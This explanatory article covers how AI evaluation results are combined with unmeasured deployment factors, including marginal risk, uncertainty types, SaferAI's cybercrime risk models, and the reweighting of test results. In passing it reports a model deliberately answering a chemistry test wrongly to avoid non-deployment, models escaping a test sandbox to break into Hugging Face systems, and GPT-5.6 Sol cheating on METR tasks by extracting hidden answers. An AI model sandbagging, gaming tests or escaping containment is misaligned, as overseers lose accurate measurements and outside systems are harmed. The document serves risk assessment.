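# Combining AI evaluation results with deployment risk factors that were not measured

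## What an evaluation measures and what a risk estimate needs

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Developers and outside testers run evaluations before a model is released and use the results to judge whether the release is safe enough and which safeguards it needs. But the harm that follows a release also depends on who uses the system and for what, which tools it can access, and how well potential victims defend themselves. Evaluations measure little of this, so anyone who bases a risk assessment on them has to fill in the rest from incident records, expert estimates or cautious assumptions, and state what is still missing.

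*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers signed at the Seoul AI summit all recommend assessing large-scale risks but leave the method mostly open. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

### Hazard, harm and risk

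Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model's ability to write working malware. Harm is the damage itself, such as a hospital losing its records. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. The paper also presents an older formulation by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario, also called a risk pathway, is the sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm.

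On these definitions, a capability score cannot be a risk because the two have different units. A test gives the percentage of tasks solved, while a release decision requires something like the chance that this model, offered in this way, will cause a billion-dollar loss within a year. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, and Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources".

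Most decisions about AI also need a comparison, since people could do harm before the system existed. Marginal risk is the risk that the system adds to what people could already do without it, using search engines, textbooks or older models. Uplift is how much the system improves a person's performance at a task. A system can provide large uplift at one task but add little marginal risk if a later step still stops the person. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a two-part series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats marginal risk as the central question for dangerous-capability tests. It likens this to the approach in the voluntary guidelines on misuse from NIST, the US standards institute. The second public draft of those guidelines, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*,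 was open for comment until March 2025.

Comparing attacks carried out with and without AI is getting harder. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks without AI to become scarce as AI spreads into ordinary work and crime. The baseline would then have to come from experiments with recruited participants.

### The main kinds of evaluation

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed way, so its results can be compared between models. Jackson and colleagues think these scores are most useful as signs that a capability exists, not as measures of how likely or consequential its use would be. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave or get past its safeguards. This produces examples of failure and some idea of the effort each one took, but not the rate at which real users would encounter them. An uplift study compares people who work with the system with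 people who work without it. Of these methods, it comes closest to measuring marginal risk, but it covers only the task studied, and CSIS points out that writing better laboratory instructions is not the same as producing a virus.

All of these can test capability (what the system can do) or propensity (what it tends to do when it has the chance). The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes testing whether a model will actually misbehave as the much harder scientific problem. One reason, according to the first part of the CSIS series, on misalignment, is that a model may act differently when it has memory, tools or a role to play, or when it has grounds to believe that it is being tested. Propensity can also distort a capability score. CSIS describes an experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo in which a model taking a chemistry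 test found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it scored too well, and reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, discusses an "evaluation gap" between pre-release test results and how systems perform in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarises the causes, which include tests that are too narrow, test questions that leaked into the training data, and differences between the test setting and the deployment. Leaked questions make a model look more able than it is, while testing a model without the tools its users will give it may make it look less able.

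### One score, two releases

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a model solves 60% of the tasks in a computer intrusion benchmark. The developer first offers it to thirty security firms and checks the 600 employees who get access. The model can only return text, not run code or open a network connection, so a person has to carry out every step. Later the developer opens the same model to the public. Its benchmark score is still 60%, but three million people sign up, and the model now has internet access and a command line.

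Suppose that one user in 10,000 would try to break into somebody else's computers. That would be 300 people among three million users, but only 0.06 among 600, so probably nobody, and vetting should lower that figure further. Each of the 300 would also need less skill than a malicious employee of a security firm, because the model can carry out the steps itself and work on several targets at a time. But the public release also reaches small firms and hospital administrators who would use the model to find and fix their own security holes. The 60% result doesn't show whether that benefit outweighs the harm from the 300 attackers.

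CSIS offers a picture for this. A gate is the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder is whatever the actor has for reaching it: expertise, money, materials, access, staff. AI adds rungs. A state laboratory may need only one more, where a novice lacks nearly all of them, so the same model moves the two by very different distances. (The height of the gate stands for difficulty. A high gate does not mean a worse harm.)

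The environment a model runs in can matter as much as who uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as related by CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Their skill was a hazard wherever they ran, but it became a harm because this environment had a way out, which no capability score would have measured.

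### Measured, left out, unknown

The factors that affect the risk of the imaginary release can initially be sorted into three groups. Some are measured, such as the success rate on the benchmark tasks. Some are known but unmodelled. For example, the assessors know that hospitals patch their software more slowly than banks do, but they leave this out of the calculation because they have no good figures. Others are unknown, such as a way of misusing the model that nobody on the team has thought of.

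A factor can leave the middle group without anyone measuring it. Once assessors put the "one user in 10,000" above into the calculation, the share of malicious users no longer counts as unmodelled, but it is still unmeasured because nobody has counted them. Readers can easily miss this, since a finished calculation presents a tested 60% and a guessed 0.01% in the same way. The product of the two is no better founded than the guess.

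The measured share can also shrink without any change to the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the behaviours and capabilities that matter in a given setting from those that evaluation has adequately characterised, and observes that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components used in deployment. A developer who connects a tested model to a payment system, for example, adds to the behaviours and capabilities that matter without extending what the tests have covered.

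Nuclear regulators have a more exact vocabulary for the same trouble. They rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a reactor accident would happen by combining the frequencies of the events that could lead to it. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that come from lack of knowledge:

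- Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of an input, for instance how often a certain component fails.
- Model uncertainty arises where analysts could represent some part of the plant in several ways and no consensus favours one of them, as with the behaviour of pump seals after a loss of cooling.
- Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model does not account for, whether the analysts know of them (a plant may have no earthquake analysis) or not.

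All three kinds of uncertainty also arise in AI risk estimates. The guess of one in 10,000 introduces parameter uncertainty. Model uncertainty arises when assessors decide whether the steps of an attack succeed or fail independently of one another. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume they do, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The slow-patching hospitals and the misuse that nobody has thought of are sources of completeness uncertainty. Giving a missing factor a value therefore turns completeness uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. The assessors know no more than before, but others can now see, dispute and vary their estimate.

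It is less clear how much the nuclear practice helps with AI. Drouin and colleagues describe the methods for parameter uncertainty as fairly mature and those for the other two kinds as less formal. Their separate procedure for missing contributors works only for omissions that somebody has noticed. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers can specify and bound the ways in which a reactor fails, but cannot do the same for general-purpose systems in open-ended use. If they are right, completeness uncertainty is the larger worry for AI, and test results help least with it.

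### The judgement inside a measurement

Even the measured factors depend on choices about how to measure them. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

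GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's overall result depends almost entirely on how METR chooses to score such runs.

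| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate ends at 40 hours, well below both other estimates, because it covers only the uncertainty left after choosing a scoring rule. In the nuclear vocabulary, the interval expresses parameter uncertainty, while the choice of rule is model uncertainty, which is much larger here. An assessor who copied "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" into a risk calculation would also be adopting METR's choice of scoring rule.

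No scoring rule is right for every purpose. If someone wants to know whether the model could carry out AI research unaided, a run in which it looked up the answer tells them nothing, and counting that run as a failure seems fair. The same run is evidence of skill to someone who worries about a model breaking out of a restricted environment. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means assuming a particular risk pathway. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

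METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement may well be sound, but it relied on evidence from outside METR's own test, namely the long-term trend in capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A simple score would not capture METR's reasoning about propensity, because a lower rate of bad behaviour would not automatically mean a lower risk. METR took the model's open cheating as a somewhat good sign, since it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It said that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

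### What a test report should state

If the use of a score depends this much on context, the people who ran the test are well placed to record some of that context. CSIS, in the second part of its series, proposes that a dangerous-capability evaluation should establish:

1. the harmful outcome in question, and the threshold for it;
2. the actor, and the resources which that actor already has;
3. which obstacle the model takes away or makes easier to get past;
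4. how much faster, larger, more dependable or harder to detect the harmful activity becomes, or how much less skill it takes;
5. where people still have to step in, and which physical limits still apply;
6. whether the same capability may also help the defence.

Developers could most easily leave out the fifth item, since testing the model does not produce it. CSIS gives examples of what it would contain: a model may explain how to enrich uranium without supplying centrifuges or fissile material, or write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the source. In research from August 2026, scientists used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The work required expert researchers, specially adapted models, computational filtering, DNA synthesis and extensive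 laboratory screening. A report that gives only the result can make it sound as if the models made the viruses on their own, and a reader who wants to know what a novice could do needs the other details more than the number 16. For the intrusion benchmark, the equivalent details would be how often a person restarted the model or corrected its course, and whether anyone was defending the target.

The list is a proposal in an introductory series, not a standard, and CSIS does not explain how to measure most of the items. Several of them, such as the actor's existing resources, are things a model tester normally doesn't know. A remaining constraint also holds only for some actors and only for a time. The expense of a laboratory stops a novice but not a state that already owns one. Screening of DNA orders is a barrier only as long as suppliers do it properly, and CSIS notes that an update to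 the US screening framework, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. Listing screening as a barrier identifies an unmeasured factor, but somebody still has to estimate how strong it is.

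## Writing the path from a test result to harm as a calculation

To combine a test result with estimates of who will use a system and what will stop them, assessors usually multiply. For deliberate misuse, the simplest version of the calculation has four terms:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The first two terms give the number of attempts, the third converts attempts into successes, and the fourth converts successes into harm. "Expected" means the average over all the ways the year could turn out, so the harm in a real year may be far higher or lower.

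In an invented case of invoice fraud, 1,000 criminals pose as suppliers and ask companies to pay into a new account. Each criminal tries 20 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. In an uplift study, people who use a new AI model succeed 3% of the time. The model also saves them work and makes the crime easier to start, so the assessors estimate that 1,200 fraudsters will each make 30 attempts a year.

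| | Actors | Attempts each | Success | Damage | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | $50,000 | $20 million |
| With the measured rise in success | 1,000 | 20 | 3% | $50,000 | $30 million |
| With the two estimated rises as well | 1,200 | 30 | 3% | $50,000 | $54 million |

The share of the $34 million increase that comes from the measured rise in success depends on the order of the rows. With success changed first, the measured rise adds $10 million and the unmeasured changes in the number of actors and attempts add the other $24 million. If the assessors had changed actors and attempts first, they would have gone from $20 million to $36 million, and the rise in success would have added the remaining $18 million. Because the terms multiply, the size of a measured effect depends on the values of the unmeasured terms. An assessor who leaves those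 terms at their old values is still making an assumption about them, and here it is probably too optimistic.

### Which terms a test can inform

Test results are most useful for estimating the probability of success. If a test records working time, it also helps estimate how many attempts a person could make, but not how many they would want to make. The number of actors and the damage depend mostly on factors outside the model.

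SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, faced this problem when it modelled ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each term for gangs that attack small firms. Some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because the hardest barrier isn't technical. These gangs rent their software from larger criminal groups, and one such group, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts thought that AI could greatly reduce the time needed to find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, but wondered whether gangs would risk the attention that many more attacks would bring. Several arguments about damage concerned the victim's finances, since gangs already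 set the ransom by what a company can afford, and a larger demand may put it out of business.

The model may affect these terms, but somebody would still have to judge the effect even if the hacking benchmark were better.

### Steps that must all succeed, and steps that are alternatives

The probability of success usually needs breaking up, since most attacks have several steps. If every step has to succeed, the probabilities multiply (an AND gate):

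P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance that its step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. If a fraudster gets into a mailbox 20% of the time, and in half of those cases finds an invoice worth altering, the chance of doing both is 10%.

The ransomware model has a longer chain. Without AI, the gang gets into the network 60% of the time, runs its code there 50%, gains administrator rights 70%, spreads to other machines 65%, locks the files 80% and collects a ransom about 30%. Five of these six steps succeed at least half the time, yet multiplying all six gives only about 3.3%. (The steps that nearly always succeed would lower this a little further.)

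Small gains compound quickly in such a chain. If AI made each of the six steps a tenth more likely to succeed, the total would rise from 3.3% to 5.8%, or by 77%. But no step can succeed more than 100% of the time. Perfect file-locking would increase the total by only a quarter, while a ransom from every victim would more than triple it. Payment depends largely on the victim's backups, insurance and company policy, and the estimates of AI's help were among the lowest for this step. A hacking test could therefore show a large improvement on a step whose success rate had little room to rise.

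If any one of several steps is enough and the attacker can try them all, it is easier to calculate the chance that every one of them fails (an OR gate):

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a gang can enter through a phishing email, which works 20% of the time, or through an unpatched server, which works 30% of the time. Both fail in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of cases, so the gang gets in 44% of the time. If AI doubles the success rate of phishing to 40%, the total rises only to 58%, because some of the newly successful emails go to companies the gang would have entered through the server anyway. The total would have doubled in an AND chain, where every step must succeed.

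SaferAI uses a third rule, CHOICE, for attackers who can try only one route, for example because a failed attempt would expose them. A gang that had to choose between the email and the server would get in at most 30% of the time. The OR formula assumes that a company that stops one route is no more likely than other companies to stop the second, and all three rules assume that the model lists every route. Later sections discuss both assumptions.

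A step can also be measured by the resources it takes an attacker, instead of by a probability. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 real incidents to identify the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps take. This shows directly where AI saves an attacker effort. SaferAI prefers probabilities because they are easier to combine across different kinds of risk, whereas measuring resources may require converting time, money and knowledge into one unit.

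### SaferAI's method

SaferAI published both papers in December 2025. The method has six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into terms, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests that indicate what AI can do, estimate how each term changes with the test results, and combine everything into a total.

A scenario is a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For attackers, SaferAI borrows a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs (level 1) to the most important operations of leading state hackers (level 5). The example lists in the methodology paper give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues narrowed these to nine by preferring attacks that have been common in the past, dropping unrealistic ones such as hobbyists attacking a power grid, removing near-duplicates, and keeping only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable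 difference. The last column of the table gives the direction of their result for the best AI models of the time, compared with no AI.

| Attacker's level | Target | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small and mid-sized firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altered invoices | Higher (largest rise) |
| 2 | Organisations with valuable data | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
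| 2 | Small and mid-sized firms | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them | Higher |
| 3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Higher |
| 3 | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| 4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Higher |
| 4 | Large electricity company serving several states | Sabotage | Higher |
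| 5 | Defence contractor | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Lower |

The team used MITRE ATT&CK to break an attack into steps. This widely used catalogue sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting in, spreading and stealing data. The team left out tactics that could fail without ruining the attack.

How finely to divide an attack into steps is a matter of judgement. Narrow questions are easier for experts to answer and more likely to match something that a benchmark tests. But an expert who is asked a broad question, such as whether a state will get into a network, can draw on past cases without knowing how each one happened. A risk model that lists particular ways in will miss some. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than a single broad estimate.

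For the baseline without AI, the team collected incident statistics, case studies and reports from police, government agencies and security firms, mostly from the previous two or three years. A specialist reviewed each model. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, SaferAI gave one reviewer twelve probabilities with the reasons for each. It had deliberately falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test was small.

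The baseline is meant to describe a world in which AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task used in the models. Murray and colleagues argue that their data come close to this because in May 2024 GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of their two benchmarks. But AI that could solve even that many tasks may have helped a little with some attacks in the baseline. If so, the calculated difference between AI and no AI is slightly too small.

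A more basic problem is that the records are incomplete. Calculating a success rate requires counting both successful and failed attacks, but criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses.

### How a benchmark score enters the calculation

The team looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. They wanted realistic tasks that researchers already trusted, that current models had not yet mastered, and that could be ranked by difficulty. Most of the candidates failed, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions. The team settled on two:

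- Cybench contains about 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the player has to break into a system or solve a puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Its measure of difficulty is how long the fastest human team took.
- BountyBench contains about 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI used the version in which the model has to find the vulnerability itself, and ranked the tasks by difficulty with the help of a language model.

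In a ransomware model, the link from a percentage score to harm is itself an estimate. The team asked people to imagine an AI that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually failed at harder ones, and to estimate what each term in the model would be if attackers had full use of that AI. A later section covers how experts, and language models playing experts, answered such questions.

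Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so someone has to decide which hypothetical AI each one resembles. The best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues knew of came from OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model, which solved five tasks. These ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty, which adds up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and those from 1 to 15 add up to 120, so the team treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. They call the procedure imperfect. It would understate the danger of an attack that requires exactly the skill tested by task 41 and overstate the danger of one that requires the skill tested by task 10.

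The final step uses Monte Carlo simulation to account for uncertainty. People gave a range for each term as well as a best guess. The simulation picks one person at random, draws a value for every term from that person's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals. The spread covers uncertainty about average harm but is a poor guide to rare disasters, which both papers recommend modelling separately.

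### What the nine models gave

With the best AI models of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The team had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to matter, so seven out of nine is not a finding about cybercrime in general, and the two exceptions are the more surprising results. One possible explanation, given in the output of the language models that supplied the estimates, is that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and part of the fall occurred because the language models tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

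An invented example shows the effect. SaferAI calculates the mean of an unbounded quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline for a number of attacks has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, so the mean is 23.5. A language model then estimates that AI will raise the most likely value to 11, but gives a range of only 5 to 20. The new mean is 11.5, about half the baseline, even though the model predicted a small increase in attacks.

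The team also used Shapley values to work out how much each of the four terms contributed to the changes. Shapley values divide a joint effect among its causes in a way that doesn't depend on the order in which the causes are considered. When the terms multiply, each term's share comes from the logarithm of its growth factor. In the fraud example, success and attempts each grew by a factor of 1.5 and actors by 1.2, so the first two account for about 41% of the change each and actors for 18%. This removes the earlier ambiguity between $10 million and $18 million, but it doesn't make the two estimated terms more reliable.

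No term dominated across the nine scenarios. A term that was crucial in one could be insignificant, or even harmful to the attacker, in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than experts, or the reverse. These findings are a reason not to treat the success rate as a proxy for the other terms, although they rest on the same uncertain estimates as the rest of the study.

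Two pairs of scenarios were meant to show whether AI lets attackers move on to larger, better-defended targets. The ransomware estimates gave no clear sign of this. The estimated number of gangs attacking small firms rose, but the number attacking large ones hardly did. For electricity companies, the results were mixed. The estimated number of attackers grew more for the large company, but the number of successful attacks grew more for the small one.

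The estimated increase in risk depends heavily on who supplied the numbers. Human experts also estimated one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and their increases in total risk were much larger than the language models', in places by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' probabilities differed by no more than 6% on average. The gap came from quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, which the language models put up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is about eleven times too low. Only language models estimated the increases for the other eight scenarios, so those may be underestimates too.

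Murray and colleagues call the exact numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to work on first. This seems right when a difference is large and has a plausible mechanism, but the two apparent reductions in risk show that comparisons aren't automatically more reliable than totals. Even the largest increase in risk estimated for AI capabilities at the time, for amateur phishing, is only weakly linked to the tests. Neither benchmark measures social engineering, so the estimators had to infer how well an AI would write a fraudulent email from how well it finds flaws in software.

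Calculating the total harm from a real release would require more terms. In the models, attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, on the grounds that safeguards could still be circumvented, and defenders don't respond with new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The scenarios cover only nine particular kinds of attack, which lowers the estimates because other cybercrime is left out.

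The scores labelled "state of the art" also no longer describe the models of autumn 2026. The team used 55% on Cybench, scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic had run 37 of the tasks), and 12.5% on BountyBench. The BountyBench score was already out of date when the team used it, because nobody had added newer models to the public ranking. In the scenario about the large electricity company, the estimators assumed that current AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that this is no longer true. The results for an AI that solves every task may now be the closer guide. However, once models have mastered a benchmark, it can't be used to distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. SaferAI chose these two benchmarks partly because models had not yet mastered them.

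### From an uplift result to the risk of an epidemic

SaferAI starts from benchmarks because they are cheap and can be repeated for every new model. According to Murray and colleagues, Righetti (2025) and Halstead and Righetti (2025) start instead from a hypothetical uplift study. They ask, for example, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. An experiment could in principle measure such a rise, and the calculation converts it into a change in the probability of a disaster.

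An example with invented numbers, which are not Righetti's, shows what lies between the two. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that somebody with this training seriously tries to cause an epidemic. Suppose also that 5% of such people could make the virus without AI, and that a person who has made it has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. The annual probability of an epidemic is then 1% × 5% × 20%, or 1 in 10,000. If 15% could make the virus with AI, the probability rises to 3 in 10,000.

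The increase of 2 in 10,000 does not depend on the starting 5%. If only 1% could have made the virus before and 11% can do so now, the increase is the same, although the risk has grown elevenfold instead of threefold. The added risk can therefore be calculated from the increase in percentage points and the other two terms, but those terms are unknown and an uplift study wouldn't reveal them. If a serious attempt is ten times as likely as assumed, the added risk is ten times as large for the same study result.

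The assumption that volunteers resemble terrorists also needs defending, and the next section discusses it. The historical record provides at least one check on the answer. Murray and colleagues observe that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline. A calculation that implied an attack every year or two would have to be wrong. But such records can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, and they don't cover attackers who have access to better AI.

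### Adding the defenders

In SaferAI's nine models, the target's security is fixed and only the attacker improves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) sketches a calculation in which both the target's security and the attacker's ability can change. The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states and arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to calculate a total by multiplying forward through the network.

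The example is phishing. Some variables describe the attacker, such as how fluently an AI writes, and others describe the defender, such as how well email filters work. Both affect the final node, whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues list evidence that could inform each part. For attackers, it includes capability tests, red-teaming, the prices of criminal AI services and past volumes of phishing. For defenders, it includes the accuracy of filters against personalised messages, the effect of staff training, how often companies update their defences, and whether they can afford them.

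Some figures in their review show how much the second list matters. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked a link in phishing emails that AI had researched and written. The rate was about the same for emails by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

As an illustration that isn't from either paper, suppose criminals send 1,000 of the AI-written emails. With no filter, they get 540 clicks, compared with 120 for ordinary phishing. If every inbox has a filter as good as the one in the study, about 28 emails arrive and 15 people click. If half the inboxes have one, there are 277 clicks, still more than twice as many as for unfiltered ordinary phishing. The filter would have to protect about 80% of inboxes to bring the number back to 120. The two papers'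 measurements therefore aren't enough to determine whether harm goes up or down, because that also depends on how many people have the filter, which neither paper measured. Criminals would also rewrite their emails once they noticed that the emails weren't arriving.

An analyst can also run a network backwards, from effect to causes. If phishing losses suddenly rise, the analyst can enter that fact at the end of the diagram and see which causes have become more likely, such as better AI writing or worse filtering. The answer is only as reliable as the network's arrows and probabilities. Jackson and colleagues quote figures from an industry group showing that observed phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. These figures could inform a variable for the volume of attacks, but they don't show how much of the rise came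 from AI.

Including defences makes the calculation more realistic, but it also requires much more data. If three variables with two states each affect whether an employee opens an email, the network needs a probability for each of the eight combinations, whereas a simple chain of three steps needs only three numbers. The network by Jackson and colleagues illustrates a structure rather than providing a finished risk estimate. When they built small trial versions, they found plenty of relevant information in reports and studies, but extracting and combining it would take a lot of work. They also conclude that there is no standard method yet for turning an evaluation result into a probability.

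## Adjusting test results to the people who will use the system

A test result is an average over the conversations that the testers chose. Real users will have a different mix of conversations, so the failure rate in deployment will usually differ from the test result even if the model behaves exactly as it did in the test. If the testers know how the two mixes differ, they can correct for it with poststratification, a technique from survey statistics. A pollster whose sample contains too many pensioners calculates the result for each age group separately, then weights each group by its share of the population. For an AI system, the calculation is:

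deployment rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of deployment × failure rate in the group)

In a hypothetical case, a model gives a harmful answer in 0.01% of ordinary conversations and in 2% of hostile ones, where the user wants help with something harmful. The testers run equal numbers of both, so the overall failure rate in testing is 1.005%. The table shows what would happen in 10 million real conversations.

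| Hostile share | Harmful answers in ordinary conversations | Harmful answers in hostile conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the test) | 500 | 100,000 | 100,500 |
| 1% | 990 | 2,000 | 2,990 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 200 | 1,199 |

Testing equal numbers of hostile and ordinary conversations still makes sense, because it produces enough failures to measure. If 0.1% of a service's conversations are hostile, a random sample of 10,000 would include about ten hostile ones, and probably no harmful answers to them. An evenly split test of the same size would include 5,000 hostile conversations, which would produce about 100 harmful answers.

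But the total depends heavily on the hostile share, which no test of the model can measure. If the share is 1% instead of 0.1%, the total is 2.5 times as large, and hostile users, who are the most likely to act on harmful answers, receive ten times as many of them. To offset the tenfold increase, the developer would have to cut the failure rate in hostile conversations from 2% to 0.2%. The share plays a similar role to the number of attackers in the previous section's equation, although it refers to conversations and not to people.

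Poststratification works best when somebody can count the population. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which applies the method to web pages, lists a known population composition as one of its two assumptions. The paper counts the pages in some categories exactly and estimates the rest from a sample. Nobody can count hostile users this way, because they have reason to look like everyone else.

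The calculation also assumes that, within each group, the model fails as often in deployment as it did in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states this assumption explicitly when it reweights language-model scores, allowing the mix of profiles to change but not the model's results within a profile. The 2% in the example would be wrong if professional red-teamers wrote the hostile prompts and real attackers were clumsier or more patient. The testers could split the hostile group into skilled and unskilled attackers, but they would then need to know two shares instead of one. Groups can also consist of questions instead of people. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), for example, reweights benchmark results by question difficulty.

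A reweighted average can also hide results for the people an assessor is most worried about. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026), which comes from commercial experiments on ranking systems, advises against the method when an experiment is about a small group of unusual users, because the average gives them so little weight. The paper also describes monitoring whether group sizes drift and showing the raw result next to the reweighted one. For the invented model, that would mean reporting the 2% as well as the overall rate of about 0.012%.

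### When a result carries over to other people

Uplift studies raise the same problem, because their volunteers are not the people who will misuse the system. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) shows when researchers may apply an experiment's result to a different population that they can observe but not experiment on. The paper calls this transportability.

Their method starts with a selection diagram. This is a diagram of causes and effects in which the analyst also marks every point where the two populations may differ. A set of algebraic rules then determines whether the effect in the new population can be calculated from the experiment together with observations of that population. If so, the rules also show which observations the analyst needs. In the simplest favourable case, the answer has the same form as before:

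effect among users = sum over all groups of (group's share of users × effect in that group in the experiment)

This adjustment is valid only if the researchers have measured and adjusted for every difference between the test participants and the system's users that changes the effect. The experiment must also have included people from every group of users. If a study had no experts, reweighting its results cannot account for the effect on experts.

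*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) says that earlier discussions in statistics, economics and the health sciences offered only verbal rules of thumb. The formal version can also show when a result doesn't carry over to a different group. Suppose that determined people get more out of an AI model than half-hearted ones, and that attackers are more determined than paid volunteers. If nobody measured determination, the volunteers' results don't carry over to attackers. But the formal version only accounts for differences that the analyst has thought of and put in the diagram.

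### Novices in a biology laboratory

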